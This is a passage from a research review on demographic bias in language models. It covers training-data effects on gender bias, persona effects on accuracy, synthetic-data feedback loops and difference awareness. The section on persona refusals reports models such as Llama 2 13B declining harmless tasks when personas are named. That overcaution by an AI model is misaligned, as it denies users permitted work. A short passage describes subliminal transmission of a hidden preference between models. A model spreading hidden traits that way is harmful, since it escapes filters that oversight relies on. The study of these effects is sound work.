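The most detailed comparison of training text with model output covers gender and occupation. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations in Dolma, the pretraining corpus for the first OLMo models. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million short texts about people in these jobs.

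The table shows the share of texts about women minus the share in Dolma, in percentage points. The base model has only been pretrained. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version was also trained on example conversations, and the Instruct version was trained on both these and pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
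| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Life, physical and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |

The base model followed the corpus closely and slightly exaggerated the shortage of women. Post-training greatly overcorrected this, especially in science and engineering. The gender balance changed least for manual jobs, so the stereotype about which jobs belong to men partly remained.

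In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating anyone's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If a base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would mean writing about women 76% of the time. Carpenters and mechanics in the stories remained overwhelmingly male.

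These results are compatible with the stable scores in the sentence tests. Post-training can make women more common in nearly every job in a model's output while nurses remain more likely to be women than carpenters are. A test that measures only stereotyped pairings or only the overall share of women can therefore miss the other.

The source of the shift is unclear. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations are more often male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither pattern explains the change. Thaler and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute. In OLMo 7B's preference data, men outnumbered women in both the preferred and rejected answers, but by more in the rejected ones, so a model could learn to use male characters less often.

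Some of the apparent shift may also come from the different prompts. Both studies gave the base models text to continue and the later versions instructions, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Post-training can't be the only source of OLMo 3's lean toward women, because its base model already overrepresented women relative to American employment figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered.

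### Changing the training text

None of these comparisons shows whether changing the training text would change the model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Pythia*, the paper that introduced those models. They repeated the last 7% of pretraining for models of four sizes, using the same text in the same order except that they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For one model, they also repeated the last 21% this way.

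Changing the pronouns in the training data reduced gender bias at every model size on two tests. On WinoBias, which tests how models match pronouns to occupations, the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. General language performance fell only slightly. Because the researchers changed only the pronouns, this is much stronger evidence that the training data causes the bias than a correlation between the two would be.

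The intervention was crude, though, because it made feminine pronouns far more common everywhere instead of balancing them within each occupation. A model that picked "she" in every sentence would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, and would look unbiased. A general shift toward "she" can't easily explain why the largest model's preference reversed, but it could explain part of the improvement in the other models.

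Models acquire these preferences early in pretraining, but altering the text in the last 7% of pretraining was enough to change them. Yahia and colleagues argue that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining rather than in post-training. The pronoun experiment supports debiasing through pretraining data, but it also suggests that later training can have a large effect if its text is different enough.

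Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch. Their models learn from about 100 million words, and each takes about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older and larger language model. In one experiment, they added a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed. This clearly reduced bias. Duplicating an equal number of random sentences reduced it only slightly, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction.

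Removing toxic sentences also reduced bias, while removing the same number of other sentences had less effect. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's biases.

Together, these experiments show that training text can cause stereotyped preferences, at least in small models and especially for gender. They don't show how much of the bias in a leading commercial model comes from any particular kind of text.

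### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how pretraining and later training influence a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran every combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases, such as the tendency to choose a treatment with a 90% survival rate over one with a 10% death rate.

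Models fine-tuned from the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are closer to one another than to outsiders. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, and grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B models that other developers had fine-tuned.

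Both scores are low, so neither grouping describes the biases well. The base models differ in size and architecture as well as training text, so the experiment shows that the base model matters but not that its training text does. The paper compares the base models with their original fine-tuned versions on three biases, and the base models scored close to zero on all three. On one test of logical reasoning, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 after fine-tuning, and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, while the base model seems to have influenced its direction.

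The study supports a general point about how training stages interact, but it is only indirect evidence about religion, race or disability because most of the 32 biases do not involve social groups.

### From sentence preferences to persona accuracy

These training studies measured which of two sentences a model prefers, which gender it gives a fictional worker, or how it responds to a misleading choice of words. None of them gave a model a persona and then checked its answers to exam questions. A model could prefer a sentence that calls Italians lazy and still solve an equation correctly when told to be Italian. Trhlik and colleagues note that earlier research found only a limited correlation between sentence tests and bias in practical tasks.

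Sentence preferences are fairly similar across seeds, data recipes and stages of training, but persona effects on accuracy vary greatly. In the same card game, for example, a white persona helped one model and hurt another. If persona effects followed directly from stereotyped associations, they should be about as stable as the associations. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models, but it suggests that something other than the associations determines whether a model uses them when it answers a question.

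One possible cause of the gaps between personas is the instruction itself. Gupta and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 to mirror the persona's abilities, and following that instruction would explain why the gaps almost disappeared when the prompt named a relevant profession. It's a weaker explanation for Claude Opus's lower accuracy with Iranian users who had little schooling, because that prompt described the user and didn't ask the model to imitate anyone.

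Instruction-following also doesn't explain why a model would associate being disabled with knowing less about law. Training text is a plausible source of that association, so both causes can contribute.

Refusal training could explain why models abstain under some personas. Developers train models to avoid harmful statements about social groups, and a model may then also decline harmless requests that mention a group. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured such refusals in 16 open models, using 15 personas, three tasks and nine versions of the prompt. The prompts asked how a member of the group would classify a text, which is slightly different from telling the model to be that person.

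The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Newer models didn't always refuse less. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2%, while the older Gemma 7B refused 0.2%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where no one's identity should matter, the average refusal rate was 1.4%.

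Across the models, Black personas led to the most refusals (14.7%), followed by white personas (12.3%). If a stereotype that Black people are less able caused the refusals, the difference should be much larger. The figures fit better with the models being cautious about particular words, which also seemed to explain Gemma 7B's refusals. But refusals can't explain the gaps that remained in ChatGPT-3.5 on questions that neither persona had refused.

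Post-training that overcorrects for bias is the most likely explanation for many of the effects that favour disadvantaged groups. It would explain why hiring preferences shifted towards Black and female applicants after GPT-3.5, and it fits the rise in female characters during OLMo's post-training. It could also explain why Claude approved more loans for religious minorities.

But nobody has traced these hiring and lending preferences through the stages of training, so pretraining text may contribute too. Overcorrection is a poor explanation for results in the other direction, such as the preference for Chinese and Caucasian men in the Singapore résumé study.

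Some apparent persona effects don't need a social explanation, because mentioning a favourite colour or including a random string in the prompt can also change a model's accuracy. Sensitivity to wording would explain why Llama 3.2 3B did badly at arithmetic with Asian and Jewish personas, and why racial terms had no consistent effect in the small models that researchers examined internally. It can't explain shifts in the same direction across thousands of matched cases, like the hiring effects, or refusals that cite the persona's disability.

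### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could combine these studies' methods to test whether learned associations cause persona effects. They would change how the training text pairs a group with a trait, retrain the model, and repeat the persona accuracy test. Religion and science would be a good choice because ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy drops in those subjects fitted a stereotype well.

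The experiment needs at least four versions of the corpus. The first is unchanged. In the second, researchers edit the text until religious and atheist people appear equally often with words for scientific ability. In the third, they reverse the original imbalance. The fourth has the same number of edits, but to unrelated words, to show the effect of editing itself. Udagawa and colleagues showed that changing such associations in a corpus is feasible. By removing most of the negative sentences about each group, they cut the probability of "terrorist" appearing with "Arab" to 46% of its original level. They didn't retrain a model on the edited corpus because of the cost.

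Every model would then receive the same post-training, with and without examples of refusals. The accuracy test would use both an instruction to mirror the persona's abilities and a plainer one, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and include meaningless labels. The main result would be the change in the gap between personas:

Effect of the text = (atheist − religious, original text) − (atheist − religious, balanced text)

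Suppose the model trained on the original text scores 60% in physics as an atheist and 48% as a religious person, while the one trained on balanced text scores 59% and 56%. The gap falls from 12 points to 3, so the altered associations account for 9 points. The other explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Associations in the text | The gap shrinks with balanced text and reverses with reversed text |
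| Obedience to the instruction | The gap is much larger when the prompt asks for the persona's abilities |
| Refusal training | The gap consists mainly of refusals and appears only after training on refusals |
| Overcorrection | A preference for the disadvantaged group appears after post-training, whichever text the model learned from |
| Sensitivity to wording | Meaningless labels change accuracy as much as religious ones |

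More than one of these results could appear. For example, if associations and obedience jointly cause the gap, balancing the text should reduce it mainly when the model is told to mirror the persona's abilities.

The model would have to be large enough for the test, and the small models that Trhlik and colleagues retrained can't handle advanced tasks. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B and 7B tended to favour particular answer letters in multiple-choice questions even after post-training, which would obscure a difference between personas. Researchers would also need to use several seeds for each version and check the post-training data, since examples written by another language model could reintroduce the original associations.

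Itzhak and colleagues describe pretraining the same model on different corpora as "costly and unrealistic". Repeating only the last part of pretraining on altered text, as in the Pythia experiment, would be much cheaper. If this narrowed the gap, it would be good evidence that the associations matter. An unchanged gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might still be using associations it learned from the earlier, unaltered text.

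## Whether using these sensitivities entrenches bias

A developer can use a persona effect without knowing what causes it. A company could try several personas in its product and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers could survey personas instead of people, and a chatbot could adjust its advice to a user's age or religion. An auditor could swap the same demographic terms to find faults in a model and to check whether a repair worked.

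The argument that these uses entrench bias applies most directly to the company that selects a persona for its score:

1. The persona changes the score because the model has learned a stereotype.
2. By choosing the persona for its score, the company treats the stereotype as a resource.
3. The model's answers then reach users, influence decisions and enter the training data of later models.
4. The company now benefits from the stereotype, so it has less reason to want it removed.

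### Choosing the persona with the best score

The first step holds for some persona effects but not all. Models learn stereotypes from training text, at least about gender, and when ChatGPT-3.5 refused to answer, its refusals mentioned disability as the reason. But favourite colours and random strings in prompts also change scores, and a company that profits from such incidental effects of wording isn't exploiting a stereotype.

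Chance alone can also produce a winner. Suppose a team tests 19 personas on about 1,000 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with every one of them. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The highest of 19 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.84 standard errors above the mean, so:

Expected lead of the best persona ≈ 1.84 × 1.5 ≈ 2.8 points

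The worst persona will trail by about the same amount. A ranking would show a gap of roughly 5.5 points between the best and worst personas even when no real difference exists. If "an Asian person" happened to score highest on a mathematics test, the result would seem to confirm a stereotype. Giving every persona the same questions shrinks the gap because their scores rise and fall together, but testing more personas widens it.

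The team can check whether the winning persona's lead came from chance by testing it on new questions, where a chance lead will disappear on average. It should also test a prompt with no persona, which on average beat every persona in Luz de Araujo and Roth's exam tests. Choosing the best demographic persona may therefore only reduce a loss that adding a persona caused.

When personas really do differ in performance, choosing between them can build a stereotype into a product. Gupta and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5's Jewish persona outperformed its Christian one in every category of science, mathematics and computing. A team that picked the better of the two for each subject would send technical questions to the Jewish persona. A correct answer would not harm the user who received it, but the team would be maintaining a rule that treats Jewish people as better at science than Christians,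 and other developers might copy it.

A persona also brings traits that nobody selected. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, then rated the responses on all four. They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 when every response gets the same rating and 1 when the ratings are evenly split. When Llama-3.3-70B was given only an occupation, its entropy was 0.05 for mood and 0.16 for personality, so it expressed both consistently without being told to. The researchers attribute this spillover to stereotypes and to the models' defaults. A model that is cheerful by default would also score low on mood, so the figures alone don't prove stereotyping. Measuring only accuracy would miss the change in either case.

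### Effects on users and decisions

A biased answer does less damage if people notice the bias and ignore it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI system. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants completed four trials, each time choosing three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled the candidates' race. The first trial had no AI advice, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice.

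The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants choosing job candidates showed little racial bias without AI advice, but followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time. The advice sometimes influenced even people who thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit association test beforehand could make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and job status.

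This is good evidence that a human reviewer may pass on a model's bias instead of correcting it. It is weaker evidence of how often real advice is that biased, because the researchers set the strength of the bias themselves. The direction of the bias may also differ in practice, since many recent models slightly favour Black names.

Bias can do more damage when many employers use the same system. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of 4 million applications to 1,700 jobs at 150 employers, all assessed by a tool from one vendor. The researchers found that such tools increased racial bias and repeatedly shut out the same people. Applying elsewhere is little help to a misjudged applicant if the next employer uses the same tool. Neither hiring study tested assigned personas, so they support the third step only for biased output in general.

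### Effects on later models

Developers already use demographic personas to generate training data. Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas are invented people whose characteristics follow census and other official statistics. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that Nvidia used the American set to produce chat and safety data for training. The company NTT DATA used the Japanese set to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, and training on them raised a model's accuracy on questions from 15.3% to 79.3%.

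Nvidia's researchers argue that basing personas on official statistics reduces skew and can help mitigate bias. Groups then appear in realistic proportions, but this doesn't correct what the model writes for each person. A data set could contain the right number of older women and still give most of them the same stereotyped questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on another model's output may learn a caricature of that model's social biases, because generated text overrepresents the most common patterns.

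In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model then generated new biographies and the researchers trained on those. In some versions of the experiment, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three examples. The researchers either kept training the latest model or restarted from an earlier one each round.

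To measure bias, they had the model choose between a person's real occupation and a related one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each occupation, they subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, then combined the differences:

Gap = √[(1/28) Σ (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)²]

The table shows this gap in percentage points. Every version started at 13.2.

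| Training text in later rounds | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Completed by the latest model, training continued | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written from examples, training continued | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Completed by the latest model, training restarted | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from examples, training restarted | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The comparison with human text shows that repeated training alone didn't widen the gap. Some of the changes closely match stereotypes. In the version that reached 20.4, the advantage for male attorneys grew from 20.5 points to 49.0, and the advantage for female nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8. These two occupations account for about two-thirds of the increase in the sum of squared gaps by the final round. The model had become much more likely to mistake a female attorney for a paralegal, or a male nurse for a physician.

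Other results are less consistent. For fashion models, the gap moved in a single round from 21 points in favour of women to 24 points in favour of men. On the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotyped preferences in this version fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The experiment shows that training on model output can amplify occupational stereotypes in a small model, but it doesn't show that every measure of bias will rise.

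Most developers would also include some human text. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues mathematically that a fairly small amount of real data can stabilise repeated training. How much bias remains depends on how strongly each model exaggerates its training text. Suppose each one adds a points of stereotyping to what it learned, and a share r of the next training set is human text. If d is the training set's excess over human text, then:

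New d = (1 − r)(d + a)

The excess stereotyping, d, settles at a(1 − r)/r, where a is the amount each model adds and r is the share of training text written by humans. If each model adds one point, the excess settles at nine points with 10% human text and at one point with 50%. Even with no excess, the model would still stereotype as much as human text does.

A model's bias may grow even when its general quality stays stable. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes repeatedly training GPT-2, a model from 2019, on political news it had generated. The model's output became more right-leaning with each cycle, and none of three countermeasures stopped this, even when they controlled the loss of quality. Political slant in an old model is only indirect evidence about demographic stereotypes, but it is a reason to measure bias separately from quality.

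Removing openly stereotyped text might not solve the problem either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how a model prompted to love cats can pass this preference to another model through answers on unrelated subjects. The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original. If a persona's assumed lack of ability spread in the same way, a filter for offensive sentences would miss it. A love of cats isn't a stereotype about people, though, so this possibility still needs testing.

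Users' reactions can also feed back into training. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, describe how a group that a model serves badly may supply less data for the next version. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a theoretical loop in which a model's output changes what users prefer, and those preferences determine which output developers keep for training. The hiring experiment makes this plausible, since participants' choices moved towards the advice they received. Training a model on the answers users prefer might then preserve a bias that they had picked up from the model.

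### The incentive to repair the model

The fourth step has the weakest support. A company that chooses a persona for its product often can't retrain the underlying model, so whether it is satisfied with the persona has little effect on whether the model gets fixed. The company that trains the model must satisfy many customers, including some whose products depend on the personas that perform badly. The argument is stronger when one company trains the model, sells the product and reports only its best score.

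Outside pressure is limited in hiring, where few laws require audits of AI screening systems for discrimination (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). Publishing persona effects can add pressure. Gupta and colleagues asked developers to cover persona responses in their alignment work, and planned to release about 1.5 million model outputs to help. Large models have since shown smaller gaps on exam questions, but the timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the improvement.

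### Simulating groups in research

Researchers who simulate a group want the persona to change the answers. The change becomes a fault when it misrepresents the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as members of a group and others as they imagined a member would, so the researchers could check which set of answers the models resembled more.

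They compared the answers on six measures in each of four models, which gave 24 comparisons per question for each group. When asked what life was like for members of their group, the personas were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On questions where identity was relevant but didn't determine the answer, this was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to properly see pictures of crowds at the border.

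The researchers trace this to how models learn. Web text rarely records its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text that sighted people wrote about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which tends to remove disagreement within a group. As a result, a persona of "a woman" may hide differences between Black and White women. This explanation would apply less to a model trained on text labelled with its authors' identities.

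A company that tested a website on simulated blind users could design it around sighted people's ideas of blindness. It could also stop consulting blind people to save money, and so lose the people who could have pointed out the mistake. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compare such simulations to earlier research that blindfolded sighted participants. They found that using names typical of a group instead of its label, or raising the temperature, reduced the problems but didn't remove them. They tested models from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

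They accept simulation in some cases, such as pilot studies or research that would expose participants to distressing material. *Persona Generators* (2026) likewise recommends that synthetic personas complement human participants, not replace them. Better source material can help. In *Synthia* (2025), personas built from real people's social media posts matched public opinion more closely and were fairer across groups.

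Many researchers don't address whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 35% discussed how representative the personas were. It also found that 43% targeted an undefined general population, though the two groups may overlap. Only five studies mentioned disability as an attribute, although a disability persona was among the most misportrayed in the comparison with real people.

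### Tailoring answers to users

Tailoring can help when a user's circumstances change what a good answer is. A blind person who asks how to fill in an online form needs instructions that work with a screen reader, so "click the green button" is useless. The user can correct this adjustment if the model has misunderstood. It also meets a need, whereas lowering a salary recommendation because the user is a woman does not.

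Group membership is often a poor guide to what one person wants. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, studied whether demographic information helps models predict who will find a text offensive. They divided each person's judgment into three parts:

Judgment = general reaction to the text + shift associated with the person's demographics + individual remainder

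Demographic information can improve the first two estimates but can't predict the remainder. If the remainders are independent and each has variance σ², their average across n readers has variance σ²/n. The remainder may completely hide the demographic shift for one reader, but averaging over 100 readers makes its variance a hundred times smaller.

The results followed this pattern. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive texts, for models that received only prompts:

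| Prediction for | Without demographics | With demographics and reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| A demographic group | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| All annotators | 67.3% | 69.0% |

No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Demographic information could still help a moderator predict how a large audience will receive a post. But a chatbot that uses it to guess what will offend one reader gains almost no accuracy, and treats that reader as typical of a group.

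Even the gains for large audiences don't come entirely from knowledge of group differences. Adding the demographic profile also improved the models' estimates of the general reaction, which shouldn't depend on who is reading.

### When groups should be treated differently

Removing all sensitivity to demographic terms would create other errors. For example, American law requires men but not women to register for a possible military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer about registration is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by always ignoring group differences. The paper introduced 16,000 questions, half of which called for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike.

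One question asks which head covering a shop with a ban on headwear could make a job applicant remove, a baseball cap or a hijab. The correct answer is the cap, because employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. The researchers used two scores:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

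Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.60 on the first measure and 600/800, or 0.75, on the second. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect on two established fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of these measures.

Prompts that warned models against bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every test. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could then answer that neither sex was. But encouraging models to notice differences led them to make more distinctions where they shouldn't.

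More capable models distinguished the two situations better but didn't recognise more of the legitimate differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognise the difference but default to the simpler rule of treating everyone equally. Its two-stage method, in which the model identifies relevant differences before making a decision, improved results across ten models.

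Some of the 16,000 questions concern values, such as whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black workers, and readers can reasonably dispute the answers. The legal and factual questions are a stronger argument against making models ignore groups altogether, but they don't justify differences in algebra performance between personas. Researchers have also reduced occupational stereotypes inside a model while largely preserving its ability to recognise demographic groups, so a repair can reduce bias without making the model ignore groups.

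### Probes and their misuse

Without demographic terms, auditors would have no direct way to find faults such as the unequal treatment of loan applicants. Probing is therefore the use that can most plausibly correct bias, but Gupta and colleagues warn that malicious people could cite findings like theirs to argue that some groups are inferior.

That argument would be a misreading of the experiment. The scores show how ChatGPT-3.5 imitated disabled people, not what disabled people know, since no disabled people took the exams and naming a relevant profession in the prompt almost closed the gap. Readers are more likely to make this mistake if they see only a ranking of groups, especially if some of the order is noise. Researchers can make it less likely by reporting, next to each group's result, the uncertainty, the score without a persona and the effect of meaningless labels.

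Probes can also give false reassurance after a repair. A developer who trains a model to ignore "a Black person" may leave the model's response to names or dialect unchanged, because different cues often have different effects. The auditor should test the repaired model with cues that the developer didn't use, and with questions that require recognising group differences. Most published probes would still leave gaps. For example, Gupta and colleagues tested only in English and acknowledge that their personas lean towards majority and Western groups.

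### When a use corrects bias and when it reinforces it

One way to judge a use of these sensitivities is to ask what would happen to it if someone removed the model's bias. A company that chose a persona because of a stereotype would lose the advantage it gained. An auditor testing for unjustified gaps would find none, which is the audit's aim. A blind user would still need instructions that work with a screen reader.

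| Use | Corrects or avoids bias | Reinforces bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a persona | The team reports the gap as a fault and uses a neutral prompt if it does as well on new questions | The team keeps a group label for its score, or presents the ranking as a fact about the groups |
| Simulating a group | Researchers check the answers with members of the group and correct the simulation | Simulated answers replace the people they are meant to represent |
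| Tailoring an answer | The system responds to a need the user has stated, and the user can change it | The system guesses a group and then gives worse answers or fewer options |
| Probing a model | The developer repairs the fault, and auditors test the repair with new cues | The developer removes only the effects that the original probe detects |

Text from any of these uses can become training data. Developers can limit the risk of entrenching bias by recording which persona produced each text, keeping enough human writing in the training data, and measuring the gaps between groups after every round. The usual quality checks can't replace those measurements. In the experiment with biographies, the model steadily improved at predicting its training text while its errors about female attorneys and male nurses multiplied.
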